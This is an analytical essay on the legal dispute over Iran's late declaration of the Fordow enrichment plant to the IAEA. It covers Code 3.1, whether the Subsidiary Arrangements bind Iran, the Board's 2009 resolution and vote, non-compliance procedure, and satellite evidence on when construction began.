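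He more often gave a different account of 2007. He said Iran had applied the newer rule voluntarily, and parliament ordered the government to stop after other countries took Iran's nuclear program to the Security Council, whose resolutions Iran regards as illegal. At the time, a government spokesman had said the cabinet made the decision. Both accounts can be true if parliament passed a general instruction and the cabinet carried it out. They explain why Iran stopped applying the rule and who gave the order, but they don't establish that Iran had the right to stop.

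Gareth Porter, writing for IPS, suggested a better legal argument. He argued that the Safeguards Agreement forbids one side to modify the Subsidiary Arrangements alone but does not mention withdrawing from part of them. He cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state may sometimes leave one provision and keep the rest. The provision must be separable and must not have been essential to the other side's consent, and continuing with the rest must not be unjust. But a state must already have a valid ground for withdrawing before these conditions apply. Porter thought that the Agency's Legal Adviser had in effect accepted them in Iran's case, although the adviser had told the Board that Iran could neither amend nor suspend the provisions on its own.

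### A backup plant in case Natanz was bombed

Iran also gave a reason for building inside a mountain and keeping quiet about it. In the October letter, it wrote that threats of military attack had increased and that it had decided to prepare "contingency centers" for various organizations. Natanz was among the threatened targets, so the Atomic Energy Organization asked Iran's Passive Defense Organization, which protects important sites, for one of these centers to continue enrichment if Natanz was attacked. Salehi described the result as "a small version of Natanz".

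Soltanieh told the Iranian news agency ISNA that the threats had left Iran no choice but to build a second plant, according to *Iran Initial Reaction to IAEA Report, Red Lines* (2009), a U.S. State Department cable summarizing the Iranian press.

None of these officials said outright that early notice would have defeated the plant's purpose, but their statements support that argument. Under the early-declaration rule, Iran would have had to give the location, purpose and capacity of its backup plant as soon as it decided to build one. An enemy planning to bomb Natanz could then have added the second site to its targets, or struck it while the tunnel was still open and workers were bringing in equipment. Under the 180-day rule, Iran could finish protecting the plant before announcing it.

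Iran had some grounds for thinking that information given to the Agency would spread. Soltanieh complained to the Board that Iran had asked inspectors to protect what they learned at Fordow and that the Agency had ignored the request. The Agency's November report gave the number of cascades and described the equipment already in place. The report went to a Board that included the United States, Britain and France, and it leaked before the Board met. In March 2010, Soltanieh cited Article 5 of the Safeguards Agreement, which requires the Agency to protect confidential information.

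However, secrecy could protect the plant for only part of its life. Even the 180-day rule requires a state to declare a plant before uranium enters it, so a lawful backup could never have enriched uranium in secret. A hidden backup also cannot discourage an attack on the main plant. The political source seems to have understood this, saying that Fordow would let "our enemy know" that nobody could interrupt Iran's nuclear work. To send that message, Iran had to reveal the plant at some point, ideally once it was well protected. This would be a coherent reason for announcing it late in construction, if Iran always meant to announce it.

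Iran had reason to fear an attack. Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and on 22 June the United States attacked three, including Fordow, according to the IAEA. The strikes make it more believable that Iran wanted a backup plant for the reason it gave, but they have no bearing on which deadline applied in 2009, because neither version of Code 3.1 has an exception for facilities that a state expects to be attacked. The strikes also do not show that declaring the plant exposed it, because Western intelligence services had found Fordow before Iran wrote to the Agency.

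### Why Iran called its letters voluntary

Iran protected its legal position by presenting its letters on Fordow and the Darkhovin power plant as voluntary cooperation. If it had said it was required to send either letter, it would have conceded that the early-declaration rule still applied.

The two rules set very different deadlines for declaring the Darkhovin reactor. Iran planned to start building it in 2011 and to commission it in 2015, so under the 180-day rule Iran probably did not have to declare it until 2014. Iran's letter of September 2009 was more than four years early under that rule, but the Agency considered the letter late because Iranian officials had already announced the decision to build.

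Calling early declarations voluntary also left Iran free to stop making them. Before the Board voted in November 2009, Soltanieh warned that a critical resolution would discourage Iran from declaring facilities early and giving inspectors full access, according to the U.S. State Department's *Board of Governors Criticize Failures* (2009), a cable from the U.S. mission in Vienna. In the same meeting, the American delegate complained that Iran kept presenting its obligations as favors.

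Iran found some support for the distinction. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, asked the Board to keep legal obligations separate from voluntary steps to build confidence. Malaysia said that Iran had met its legal obligations. But the movement dropped a reference to the modified Code 3.1 from its draft statement. Egypt, which had read out the movement's statement, also spoke for itself and called on Iran to apply the modified code.

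Iran held to its position after the resolution passed. In a note of 1 March 2010, it told the Agency to make any request for design information on Darkhovin, Arak or new enrichment plants under the 1976 version of the code (IAEA, *Comunicación de fecha 1 de marzo de 2010 de la Misión Permanente*, 2010). In June, Soltanieh refused to answer the Agency's questions about when Iran had designed Fordow and what the plant was originally for. He argued in a letter that Iran had met its duties by submitting the questionnaire and that the agreement gave the Agency no right to ask for more (IAEA, *Comunicación de fecha 8 de junio de 2010*, 2010).

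Iran's refusal to discuss dates follows from its legal position, since under the 180-day rule it does not matter when a state decides to build. Its refusal to discuss purpose is harder to defend, because Article 43 of the agreement, which Soltanieh quoted in full, lists a facility's purpose among the first things a state must declare. His objection therefore depends on distinguishing the purpose Iran declared in 2009 from the one it had in mind when the project began.

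## The case that Iran declared the plant years late

The Agency's staff, the three Western governments and most of the Board held that Iran had never validly left the early-declaration rule. If they were right, Iran declared Fordow late even though the plant contained no uranium in September 2009.

### Why the Agency held that the rule still applied

Article 39 of the Safeguards Agreement allows the Subsidiary Arrangements to be changed "by agreement between the Government of Iran and the Agency". In February 2003 both sides agreed to replace the 180-day rule with the early-declaration rule. After that, Iran needed the Agency's consent to restore the older rule, and the Agency never gave it.

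Iran wrote in March 2007 that it was suspending the rule. The IAEA replied in its report of 23 May 2007 that the agreement contains no mechanism for suspending provisions of the Subsidiary Arrangements. Article 24 of the agreement requires both parties to consent to any amendment, and Article 26 keeps the agreement in force for as long as Iran belongs to the NPT.

Iran's agreement with the IAEA also has a dispute procedure, under which Iran could ask for consultations, take a question of interpretation to the Board, or demand a tribunal of three arbitrators whose decision would bind both sides. Neither side is known to have asked for a tribunal. Iran therefore acted on its own reading without testing it, though no independent ruling supports the Agency's reading either.

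Iran had followed the Article 39 procedure to change its Subsidiary Arrangements one week before it claimed that it could undo another part of them by letter. On 22 March 2007 it agreed with the Agency on tighter safeguards at Natanz, including unannounced inspections. According to Acton, improvements of this kind required changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements.

Another argument against a right to suspend the rule is that a government could follow it while it had nothing to hide, suspend it when it wanted to build in secret, and resume it afterwards. By its own account, Iran decided to build Fordow later in the same year it suspended the rule.

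In the Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iran Did Not Meet Safeguards Obligations at Qom* (2009), Peter Crail called this a "possible loophole" and said Iran had made similar claims when Natanz was revealed in 2002. Iran was entitled to that defense then, but gave it up when it accepted the new rule in 2003.

### What the Agency told Iran between 2007 and 2009

Iran's announcement of the cabinet's decision, in Iran Watch's *Iran Will No Longer Report New Nuclear Plants* (2007), explained the difference between reporting a plant at the initial stage and reporting it six months before commissioning, so the government evidently understood which duty it was dropping.

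The Agency wrote to Iran on 30 March 2007 asking it to reconsider, and the dispute then spread to the Arak reactor. In letters of 13 April, 25 April and 14 May, Iran argued that because it had returned to the older rule, an inspection there was also unjustified at such an early stage of construction. The Agency replied on 18 April and 7 May, and set out its Article 39 argument for the Board later that month.

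In June, almost a dozen other governments asked Iran to reconsider its recent decisions, which included suspending the code and stopping inspections at Arak, according to the U.S. Mission in Vienna (2007). In December, the Agency began asking for design information on the Darkhovin power plant.

ElBaradei told the Board on 2 March 2009 that Iran had not implemented the modified code, the U.S. Mission in Vienna (2009) reported. At the same meeting, the IAEA Legal Adviser cited the Agency's 30 March 2007 letter and repeated its argument.

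By Iran's own account, it decided to build Fordow in the second half of 2007. By then it already had the Agency's objection in writing. Iran may have sincerely disagreed, but it could not claim to be unaware. It could also have protected its legal position without hiding the plant, by declaring Fordow in 2007 while denying that it had to, as it did in 2009.

### Two years late on Iran's own dates

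The IAEA concluded in its November 2009 report that Iran had told it about the plant too late, which was "inconsistent with its obligations" under the Subsidiary Arrangements. In the Agency's view this was so even if Iran had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, as it said. The Agency had satellite images and information from several governments that pointed to an earlier start, but its legal conclusion did not depend on them.

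Iran's own date and the Agency's reading of Article 39 are enough to make the notice about two years late. Acton (Carnegie Endowment, 2009) had already concluded on the day of the Pittsburgh announcement that the charge stood whether Iran made its decision before or after March 2007.

Iran also missed later deadlines under the early-declaration rule, which required further reports as a project advanced. Iran sent none until construction at Fordow was well under way.

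Arms Control Today observed that the Agency had gone further than in its earlier calls on Iran to apply the rule. The Agency now told the Board in a report that the rule bound Iran and that Iran had failed to follow it at the Fordow enrichment plant. It reached the same conclusion about Darkhovin.

ElBaradei had already said as much in public. In an interview with CNN-India, which Reuters reported on 30 September, he acknowledged Iran's explanation that it had kept quiet because it feared an attack. "Nonetheless, they have been on the wrong side of the law," he said. His judgment carries some weight because he was not an ally of the governments accusing Iran.

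Christopher Ford, a former US State Department official, called the Agency's phrase "inconsistent with its obligations" a bureaucrat's way of saying that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations again (*More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, 2009). He counted Fordow and Darkhovin as two new violations and argued that the Agency's statute required the Board to report them to the Security Council.

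### The harm the Agency named

The Agency said late notice mattered because it left less time to plan safeguards for a new plant and weakened confidence that Iran was not building others.

The Legal Adviser had described part of the planning problem in March 2009, in connection with Arak. If inspectors cannot visit during construction, they are less able to ensure that a facility has no built-in "diversion pathway", a route for removing nuclear material unnoticed. At Fordow this harm was limited. Inspectors missed the early construction, but they saw the whole plant before any centrifuges arrived and more than a year before the planned start.

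The loss of confidence was more serious. Under the early-declaration rule, a state that has declared no new plants should have none under construction. Under the 180-day rule, the lack of a declaration means only that no new plant is due to receive uranium in the next six months, so the Agency can infer very little from it about what the state is building.

Sweden, speaking for the European Union, reminded the Board that in a letter of 1 October 2008 Iran had denied having any undeclared nuclear activity or material. By Iran's own account, work on Fordow had started about a year before that letter. Iran could answer that an empty plant contained no nuclear material and that the 180-day deadline was still far off. That defense may be literally correct, but it makes any similar assurance much less useful.

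The Agency ran into the same difficulty in October 2009, when it asked whether Iran had other undeclared plants. Iran replied that it had none under construction or in operation, and that it would report future ones "according to Iran's obligations". The reply did not cover plants that Iran had decided to build but not yet started, and Iran still held that the 180-day rule defined its obligations. The Agency's follow-up letter of 6 November therefore asked specifically about decisions to build.

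The IAEA (2009) reported in June, before Fordow became public, that Iran was the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force that was not applying the early-declaration rule. This comparison excludes the many countries with little or no nuclear material that had not yet accepted the rule.

### The Board's resolution of 27 November 2009

The Board debated the report on 26 and 27 November. ElBaradei repeated the finding that Iran had given notice late and told the Board that the wider investigation of Iran's program had reached a "dead end" unless Iran engaged fully. According to the U.S. Mission in Vienna, the American delegate said the dispute over Code 3.1 might have seemed academic to some before Fordow.

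Germany submitted a resolution that it had agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. In the preamble, the Board repeated the Agency's wording that Iran's failure to give notice was "inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements". It added that the failure did not help to build confidence and raised the question of whether Iran had other hidden plants. It did not use the term "non-compliance".

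The Board then urged Iran to stop construction at Fordow immediately, apply the modified Code 3.1, and explain the plant's purpose and history. It also called on Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared facility. *Letter dated 7 December 2009 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2009) forwarded the Board's resolution to the UN Security Council at the Agency's request.

The Board passed the resolution by 25 votes to 3, with six abstentions. It was the Board's first resolution on Iran since February 2006, when the vote was 27 to 3 with five abstentions. Many delegations were thinking about a separate negotiation over ElBaradei's proposal that Iran send most of its enriched uranium abroad in return for fuel for its Tehran research reactor. The table draws on a second cable about the meeting, the U.S. Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/Iran* (2009), and on the mission's account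 of the debate.

| Country | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba | Against | The resolution would worsen the political climate |
| Malaysia | Against | Iran had met its legal obligations, and the resolution would harm dialogue |
| Venezuela | Against | The resolution would worsen the climate for talks |
| Brazil | Abstained | Governments should avoid anything that might disrupt talks on the fuel deal |
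| Egypt | Abstained | The timing was wrong, and the text ignored the wider Middle East |
| Pakistan | Abstained | A confrontational step could threaten recent progress |
| South Africa | Abstained | Its representative had complained about the resolution's scope |
| Turkey | Abstained | The resolution would wreck the fuel deal, in which Turkey hoped to play a part |
| Afghanistan | Abstained | None recorded |
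| Azerbaijan | Absent | Supporting the text would be difficult for a neighbor of Iran, according to a Russian account |

Most of these objections were about diplomacy, and only Malaysia defended Iran's legal position. Turkey privately told the Americans that it did not disagree with the text. South Africa asked Iran to apply the modified code. Egypt said it was disappointed that Iran had built Fordow after repeatedly assuring the Agency's members that it was hiding nothing. Support for the Agency's view of the rule therefore probably extended beyond the 25 votes.

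The vote was still political, and the United States and its European partners had lobbied hard for it in Vienna and in national capitals. India's mission warned on 26 November that it would have to abstain if the vote came that day, and it did not receive instructions to vote yes until the next morning. Glyn Davies, the US ambassador, presented the result as a way to push Iran toward the fuel deal and told reporters that "patience is running out", according to the Los Angeles Times' *IAEA board votes to censure Iran*.

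ElBaradei had privately asked Davies that morning to withdraw the resolution because he expected Iran to respond by cutting its cooperation. He was objecting to the resolution as a tactic, since he had told the Board a day earlier that Iran's notice was late.

Soltanieh called the resolution "hasty and undue", according to Reuters' *IAEA votes to rebuke Iran over cover-up* (2009). Within days Iran announced that it would build ten more industrial-scale enrichment plants.

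### The separate charge under Security Council resolutions

Iran was also accused of violating Security Council orders to suspend enrichment, a charge that did not depend on when it notified the Agency. On 23 December 2006 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737, which ordered Iran to suspend its enrichment-related activities without further delay. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment*, 2006). It repeated the demand in resolution 1747 in March 2007 and in two further resolutions in 2008.

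Building a new enrichment plant defied those orders even if Iran was right about the 180-day rule. Had Iran declared Fordow on the day it decided to build the plant, it would have satisfied Code 3.1 but still breached resolution 1737, because the Council required it to stop building, not just to provide information.

In a single paragraph of its resolution, the Board wrote that Iran had built the plant "in breach of" its obligation to suspend enrichment, but used the milder phrase "inconsistent with" for the late notice.

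The late-2007 date helps Iran under Code 3.1, but it also means that Iran chose to build a new enrichment plant after the Council had twice ordered it to suspend enrichment.

Iran answers that the orders themselves were unlawful. *Communication Dated 5 March 2014* (2014), from Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA, calls them "illegal" resolutions against peaceful nuclear activities. Iran objected because, according to the 2007 cabinet announcement, it believed the Council was trying to take away its rights under the NPT, which recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

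Iran's right to enrich uranium under the NPT is a weak defense against a Chapter VII order. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter duties priority over their duties under other treaties. Iran would have to show that the Council had exceeded its powers, which is much harder than showing that the NPT permits enrichment. The Council had also offered to lift its sanctions if Iran suspended its enrichment work, so it had not declared that the right had ended.

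Even if Iran was right about the Security Council, that would not settle the dispute over Code 3.1, because Iran had agreed to the early-declaration rule with the Agency and Article 39 makes no exception for disagreements with the Council.

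## Whether the rule was legally binding and how serious the breach was

The Agency's case depends on the Subsidiary Arrangements being legally binding. If they are only working guidelines, Iran broke no law by ignoring them, whichever version of Code 3.1 was current. Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, made this argument in 2010 in *The Qom Enrichment Facility*. People who think the rule was binding disagree about how serious the breach was, and the Agency's own lawyer took a milder view than many of Iran's critics.

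### Joyner's argument that only the treaty bound Iran

Joyner begins by conceding that if the Subsidiary Arrangements are a treaty, Iran probably could not drop part of them alone. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one side of a two-party treaty with no exit clause normally cannot end or suspend it without the other's consent. His case therefore depends on showing that the Arrangements are not a treaty, although Acton and the IAEA Legal Adviser had assumed they were.

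He first argues that international lawyers seldom call a treaty an "arrangement" and more often use the word for non-binding accords, such as the Basel standards for banks and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political declaration by European and North American governments. He admits that a name cannot settle whether an agreement is binding.

Joyner argues that an agreement is a treaty if the parties intended it to bind them and showed this in how they concluded it. The Safeguards Agreement easily meets this test. Under Article 25, it entered into force only when Iran notified the Agency in writing that it had met its constitutional requirements, and Article 24 requires the same procedure for any amendment. Because Iran's constitution requires parliament to approve international agreements, Joyner reasons that Iranian negotiators would have insisted on a parliamentary vote before accepting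 anything binding.

The Subsidiary Arrangements have no such procedure. Article 40 mentions their entry into force without specifying how it happens, and Article 39 allows officials to change them by agreement, without amending the treaty. Joyner takes this contrast as evidence that Iran, at least, did not intend them to be binding. He adds that governments often choose non-binding documents for technical matters that will need frequent changes, partly to avoid going back to their parliaments each time.

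If Joyner is right, neither version of Code 3.1 was legally binding, and Iran was bound only by Article 42 of the treaty, which requires design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. Fordow still held no nuclear material in September 2009, so he concludes that Iran's letter met the only binding deadline.

Joyner described Iran's conduct as "legal brinksmanship" and worried that Iran could come close to being able to build a bomb without formally breaking its agreements.

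### How well the argument fits the treaty

In Iran's safeguards agreement, the word "arrangement" is weak evidence that a document isn't legally binding. Article 14 covers the case where Iran wants to take nuclear material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. In the text published by the IAEA, Iran and the Agency must then make "an arrangement" that determines when safeguards will not apply. Such an arrangement clearly has legal effect, because it suspends inspections of nuclear material.

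The procedures did differ, but Andreas Persbo offered a simpler explanation in *Acton vs Joyner*, his March 2010 reply to Joyner. Persbo (2010), then head of VERTIC, a London organization that studies how to verify treaties, reads Article 39 as letting officials change the Subsidiary Arrangements without ratifying the treaty again. On this reading, parliament approved the method when it approved the treaty, so officials did not need to ask it again.

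Persbo also pointed out that the Subsidiary Arrangements enter into force, as contracts do. Joyner mentions the phrase but never explains why a set of guidelines would need to enter into force. Article 40 gives the two sides a target of ninety days to bring the arrangements into force, which they can extend only by agreement.

Joyner's constitutional argument cites Article 77 of a constitution that Iran adopted after its 1979 revolution, five years after the Safeguards Agreement entered into force, so the negotiators cannot have had it in mind. Part of his argument still holds, because the previous constitution also gave parliament a say over treaties. But governments can bind themselves without a parliamentary vote. Article 13 of the Vienna Convention, one of the articles Joyner cites for his test, covers agreements made by exchanging documents, and Iran and the Agency adopted the early-declaration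 rule in 2003 by exchanging letters.

Persbo mainly objects that the treaty would not work without the Subsidiary Arrangements. He accepts that the treaty is not explicit about their legal force, but finds it "littered with functional references" to them. Christopher Ford, the former US official, took the same side in a 2012 debate with Joyner and Persbo in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Ford (2012) listed eight treaty articles that leave essential details to the Subsidiary Arrangements.

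Article 68, one of the clearest examples, requires Iran to report without delay if it may have lost more nuclear material than the limits set in the Subsidiary Arrangements. If those limits are optional, nobody can tell when the duty to report begins. Article 76, another example, restricts routine inspections to "strategic points" named in the Subsidiary Arrangements. This restriction protects Iran, but inspectors would have no clear duty to respect it if the Arrangements were not binding.

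Ford also cited Article 60, which requires Iran to write its reports in English, French, Russian or Spanish unless the Subsidiary Arrangements specify otherwise. He argued that a document that can override the treaty must itself be binding. This is weaker evidence, because a treaty can allow its parties to waive a minor requirement informally.

In the same debate, Joyner (2012) replied that these articles only list the subjects the Subsidiary Arrangements should cover and do not settle how the two documents are related. That is a fair answer for some articles, such as Article 51, which leaves the description of Iran's records to the Subsidiary Arrangements. It fails for Article 68, because a state that ignored the limit on losses would break the treaty itself.

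It also fits Article 42 poorly. In 2010 Joyner quoted only the end of the relevant sentence, which requires information "as early as possible". Under the first part of that sentence, the time limits for new facilities "shall be specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements". The parties would probably not have called something a time limit if Iran was free to miss it.

Persbo does overstate how much the treaty depends on the Subsidiary Arrangements. Under Article 40, the Agency can begin applying safeguards to Iran's listed nuclear material before the Arrangements enter into force, and under Article 76 inspectors have wider access until the strategic points have been fixed. But safeguards could hardly continue for decades without the Arrangements, and neither article sets a date for reporting a new plant.

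Ford gives the most complete reply to Joyner in *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* (2012). He argues that the Subsidiary Arrangements get their binding force from the treaty that parliament ratified, because the treaty requires the two sides to make them and provides a way to change them. He found no party that had treated them as optional before Iran's March 2007 letter. Even then, Iran seemed to accept that the 1976 version bound it, although it had adopted that version in the same way as the new one.

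Iran's behavior does not fit Joyner's theory well, because Iran's argument about ratification would be irrelevant if the document were only guidance. Iran came closest to his position when Soltanieh called the early-declaration rule a recommendation, and when Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA wrote in a March 2014 letter that Iran had "voluntarily implemented" the rule from 2003. Both statements came years after the dispute began, so they are poor evidence of what Iran intended when it accepted the rule.

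When Joyner wrote, neither side had published the best evidence, which would be the Subsidiary Arrangements and the letters of 1976, 2003 and 2007. He acknowledged that outsiders probably could not reach a final judgment without them. If Iran's 2003 letter described the change as a voluntary measure, for example, his case would be considerably stronger. On the published text, though, the view that the rule was binding is more convincing. The question became less important after June 2010, when the Security Council ordered Iran in resolution 1929 to apply the rule, but that was too late to affect the Fordow declaration.

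### Iran's position if only Article 42 applied

Joyner's theory may help Iran less than it first appears, because if Code 3.1 is not binding, Iran also loses the 180-day rule, which was its main defense.

Joyner treats any notice given before nuclear material arrives as enough to satisfy Article 42. But this reading gives no weight to the article's words "as early as possible". By Iran's own dates, it could have sent the same brief letter about two years earlier, and that delay is hard to defend on an ordinary reading of the phrase.

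Iran's best answer would be that the Agency itself had for many years accepted 180 days' notice as early enough. The Agency's Legal Adviser relied on the same history in March 2009.

### The Legal Adviser's middle position

The IAEA Legal Adviser was answering a question about how to classify three of Iran's actions: keeping inspectors away from the Arak reactor, not applying modified Code 3.1, and withholding design information on the Darkhovin power plant.

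The adviser considered Iran bound by the code and found its conduct inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements. But the adviser wrote that it was "difficult to conclude" that following the 180-day rule was, in itself, a breach of the Safeguards Agreement. Article 42 is broadly worded, and the Agency had accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying it for some 22 years before the Board adopted the new rule in 1992. The article's wording did not change that year, so it would be odd if conduct that had always complied with it suddenly became a breach.

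The adviser also pointed out that many NPT members did not yet have to declare new plants early. They included more than 60 countries with simplified arrangements for states with little or no nuclear material, and 27 with no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

The adviser was stricter about Arak, finding that Iran's refusal to admit inspectors there was inconsistent with the Safeguards Agreement itself, because the inspectors' right to visit comes from Article 48, not from Code 3.1. On this reasoning, closing a declared site to inspectors was a more serious legal failure than declaring a new one late.

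The adviser's position falls between Joyner's and Ford's. Joyner thought Iran had broken no legal duty, while Ford held that each failure to meet the early-declaration rule was a safeguards violation. The adviser thought Iran could break a binding rule in the Subsidiary Arrangements without necessarily breaking the safeguards agreement itself. The distinction matters because the Agency can use its strongest powers, including a report to the Security Council, when a country fails to comply with its safeguards agreement.

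The Agency kept to this view after Fordow became public. When ElBaradei criticized the late notice in November 2009, he followed the adviser's wording and referred only to obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements. Acton had gone further in September and written of a "charge of non-compliance".

One reason to doubt that the adviser's reasoning fully covers Fordow is that Article 42 leaves the time limits to the Subsidiary Arrangements, so what it requires may depend on what each country has agreed. The 180-day rule could have satisfied Article 42 for Iran in 1990 and stopped satisfying it when Iran accepted an earlier deadline in 2003. The adviser did not discuss this possibility.

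The adviser's statement concerned Arak and Darkhovin, which were already public, whereas Iran had hidden Fordow. The adviser wrote that giving information late was not a breach "in itself", which left room for a harsher judgment where a country had also hidden the plant. ElBaradei did not make that judgment in his November statement.

### What a finding of non-compliance does

Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, sets out the procedure for handling non-compliance. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then "shall" call on the country to correct any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and "shall" report it to the Agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

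Ford relied heavily on the word "shall" in the Agency's Statute when he wrote about Fordow in November 2009. He thought inspectors establish non-compliance as a technical fact, and the Board must then report it. He conceded that another report was hardly necessary in practice, since the Security Council had already adopted several resolutions on Iran. But he argued that the Agency could not demand strict obedience from countries while ignoring its own Statute.

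The Legal Adviser had rejected this reading in March. In the adviser's view, "non-compliance" has no special meaning for safeguards agreements and does not oblige the Board to do anything. The adviser relied on Article 19 of Iran's agreement, under which the Board "may" report Iran if it finds that the Agency cannot verify that Iran has not diverted nuclear material. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance existing safeguards provide and give Iran every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

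Ford later observed that this is a low standard, because the Board does not have to show that Iran diverted anything. Even so, late notice of Fordow does not easily meet it. The plant had no nuclear material to divert, and a hidden building could raise suspicions about material elsewhere without showing that the Agency had lost track of any.

The Statute's wording supports Ford on one point and the adviser on another. The Board has to report non-compliance that "it finds", so the Board, not the inspectors, seems to decide whether non-compliance exists. But once the Board has made a finding, "shall report" is hard to read as optional, although the Statute sets no deadline.

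In practice, the Board has waited months between finding Iran in non-compliance and reporting it to the Security Council. It made its first finding in September 2005 and reported Iran in February 2006. It made another finding on 12 June 2025 and left the timing of the report for later. Almost fifteen months passed before the Board voted for the report on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

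A report also does not oblige the Security Council to act. Pollack notes in *The Vienna-New York Two-Step* that the Council imposed no sanctions after the Board reported Romania in 1992 and Libya in 2004, because both governments seemed to be cooperating. The Libya resolution used the word "noncompliance" and cited Article XII.C, but it sent the case to the Council only for information.

The Board had also reported Libya, which Joyner overlooked in 2012 when he wrote that, of four countries with recent safeguards failures, it had referred only Iran. His complaint about unequal treatment still has some basis, because the Board did not refer the other two, South Korea and Egypt. In his 2016 book, *Iran's Nuclear Program and International Law*, he broadened the complaint, accusing Western governments and the Agency of applying nuclear law to Iran in a prejudiced and inconsistent way. Unequal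 enforcement is a reason to distrust the Board's motives, but it does not change what Iran had agreed to.

### How the Board described Iran's failures

News reports disagreed about what the Board had done on 27 November 2009. The Washington Post reported that the Board had found Iran in "breach of its obligation", while the New York Times wrote that the resolution fell short of formal non-compliance. Pollack first sided with the Post. Mark Fitzpatrick, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, then sent him the wording of the 2005 finding, and Pollack accepted that the Times was right on this point.

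The table compares the 2005 and 2009 resolutions with the resolution in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Ford's 2012 history describes the failures that led to the 2005 finding.

| Resolution | What Iran had done | The Board's description | Finding of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Failed to report nuclear material and the places where it processed and stored it | "failures and breaches" of the Safeguards Agreement | Yes |
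| November 2009 | Declared Fordow late | "inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements" | No |
| June 2025 | Failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities | "failures to uphold its obligations" | Yes |
| June 2025 | Refused to apply the modified Code 3.1 | "contrary to the legal obligations that it had accepted in 2003" | No |

Both findings of non-compliance mainly concerned nuclear material that Iran had not declared. This fits an inspection system used to track material and helps explain why the Board treated an empty enrichment plant differently.

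The placement of the Board's criticism also matters. In the 2009 resolution, the criticism of the late notice is in the preamble, where the Board gives its reasons, while the findings of 2005 and 2025 are in the numbered paragraphs, where it makes decisions. In 2009 the Board could also have used Article 18 of Iran's agreement to declare that applying the rule was "essential and urgent" and call on Iran to do so without delay, but it only urged Iran to apply the rule. From 2020 the Board used the stronger wording in its resolutions about undeclared nuclear material.

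Fitzpatrick thought the Board should have found Iran in non-compliance over Fordow. He suspected the drafters had left the term out to win more votes and to preserve a small chance of the deal on fuel for Iran's research reactor. The reasons governments gave for abstaining make his suspicion plausible. But the drafters also had a legal reason for caution, since the Agency's lawyer had doubted in March that breaking the rule amounted to a breach of the Safeguards Agreement.

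A week before the vote, Ford had predicted that nobody would report the new violations to the Security Council. He was partly wrong, because the Board asked the Director General to send its resolution there, but it did not make the finding of noncompliance that he thought the facts required. The omission had little immediate effect on Iran because, as Pollack observed, the Security Council was already dealing with its case and could base further sanctions on the 2005 finding.

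By June 2025 the Board was more explicit that the rule was binding, calling application of the modified Code 3.1 a "legal obligation" and writing that Iran's refusal undermined effective safeguards. But the finding of non-compliance was in a separate paragraph and still rested on Iran's failure to explain undeclared nuclear material.

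## When Iran decided to build the plant

Iran says it followed the early-declaration rule from February 2003 until its letter of 29 March 2007. If it decided to build the Fordow plant during those four years, it broke a rule it then accepted, and only Joyner's argument that the rule was never binding would excuse it. If it decided after the letter, it can argue that it had already returned to the 180-day rule.

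The date also affects how the letter looks. If Iran dropped the rule and later chose to build the plant, it had at least announced the change first. If the plant came first, the letter looks more like an attempt to give legal cover to a secret project already under way.

In 2009 both sides argued about when "construction" began, but Code 3.1 depends on when Iran decided to build the plant. An army can dig a tunnel for ammunition years before the government decides to put centrifuges in it, so evidence about the tunnel may give too early a date for the decision. Evidence about equipment gives too late a date, because the equipment can arrive long after the government decides to build.

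The installation of equipment is the easiest stage to put a date on, since Iran was installing the first of it by early 2009. The centrifuges came later, and according to the IAEA there were none in the plant on 26 May 2010.

### What satellite images show

Commercial satellite images give a rough date for the digging. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published its first analysis of them within days of the Pittsburgh announcement. The table draws on two 2009 papers by the institute's satellite imagery specialist, Paul Brannan, *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* and *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*.

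| Date of image | What Brannan saw |
|---|---|
| February 2000 | No tunnel entrances |
| 6 June 2004 | Two covered tunnel entrances and a pile of excavated earth |
| 24 March 2005 | Little change |
| 30 January 2006 | Little change |
| 10 June 2006 | No sign of renewed construction |
| 17 or 19 June 2007 (Brannan gives both dates) | Construction materials near the entrances, and possible cement storage |
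| January 2009 | Much more construction and excavation |
| 27 September 2009 | Work continuing, with the entrances and a new excavation covered |

Brannan concluded that Iran began building the enrichment plant between 10 June 2006 and the middle of June 2007. So much material had arrived by then that he thought work had started at least several weeks, and possibly months, earlier. Iran's claim that construction began in the second half of 2007 therefore looked wrong to him, though perhaps by only a month or two.

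Iran sent its letter within that one-year period, so Brannan's images alone cannot show that work started before the letter. Construction that began in April or May 2007 could have produced the same scene. But in that case Iran would have had to decide on the plant, choose a site and bring in the materials within about 80 days of sending the letter, which would have been fast.

The IAEA also had images of the site, and in October 2009 it told Iran that they showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006 onward. Since Brannan saw no new work in an image from 10 June 2006, construction probably resumed in the second half of that year, at least three months before the letter.

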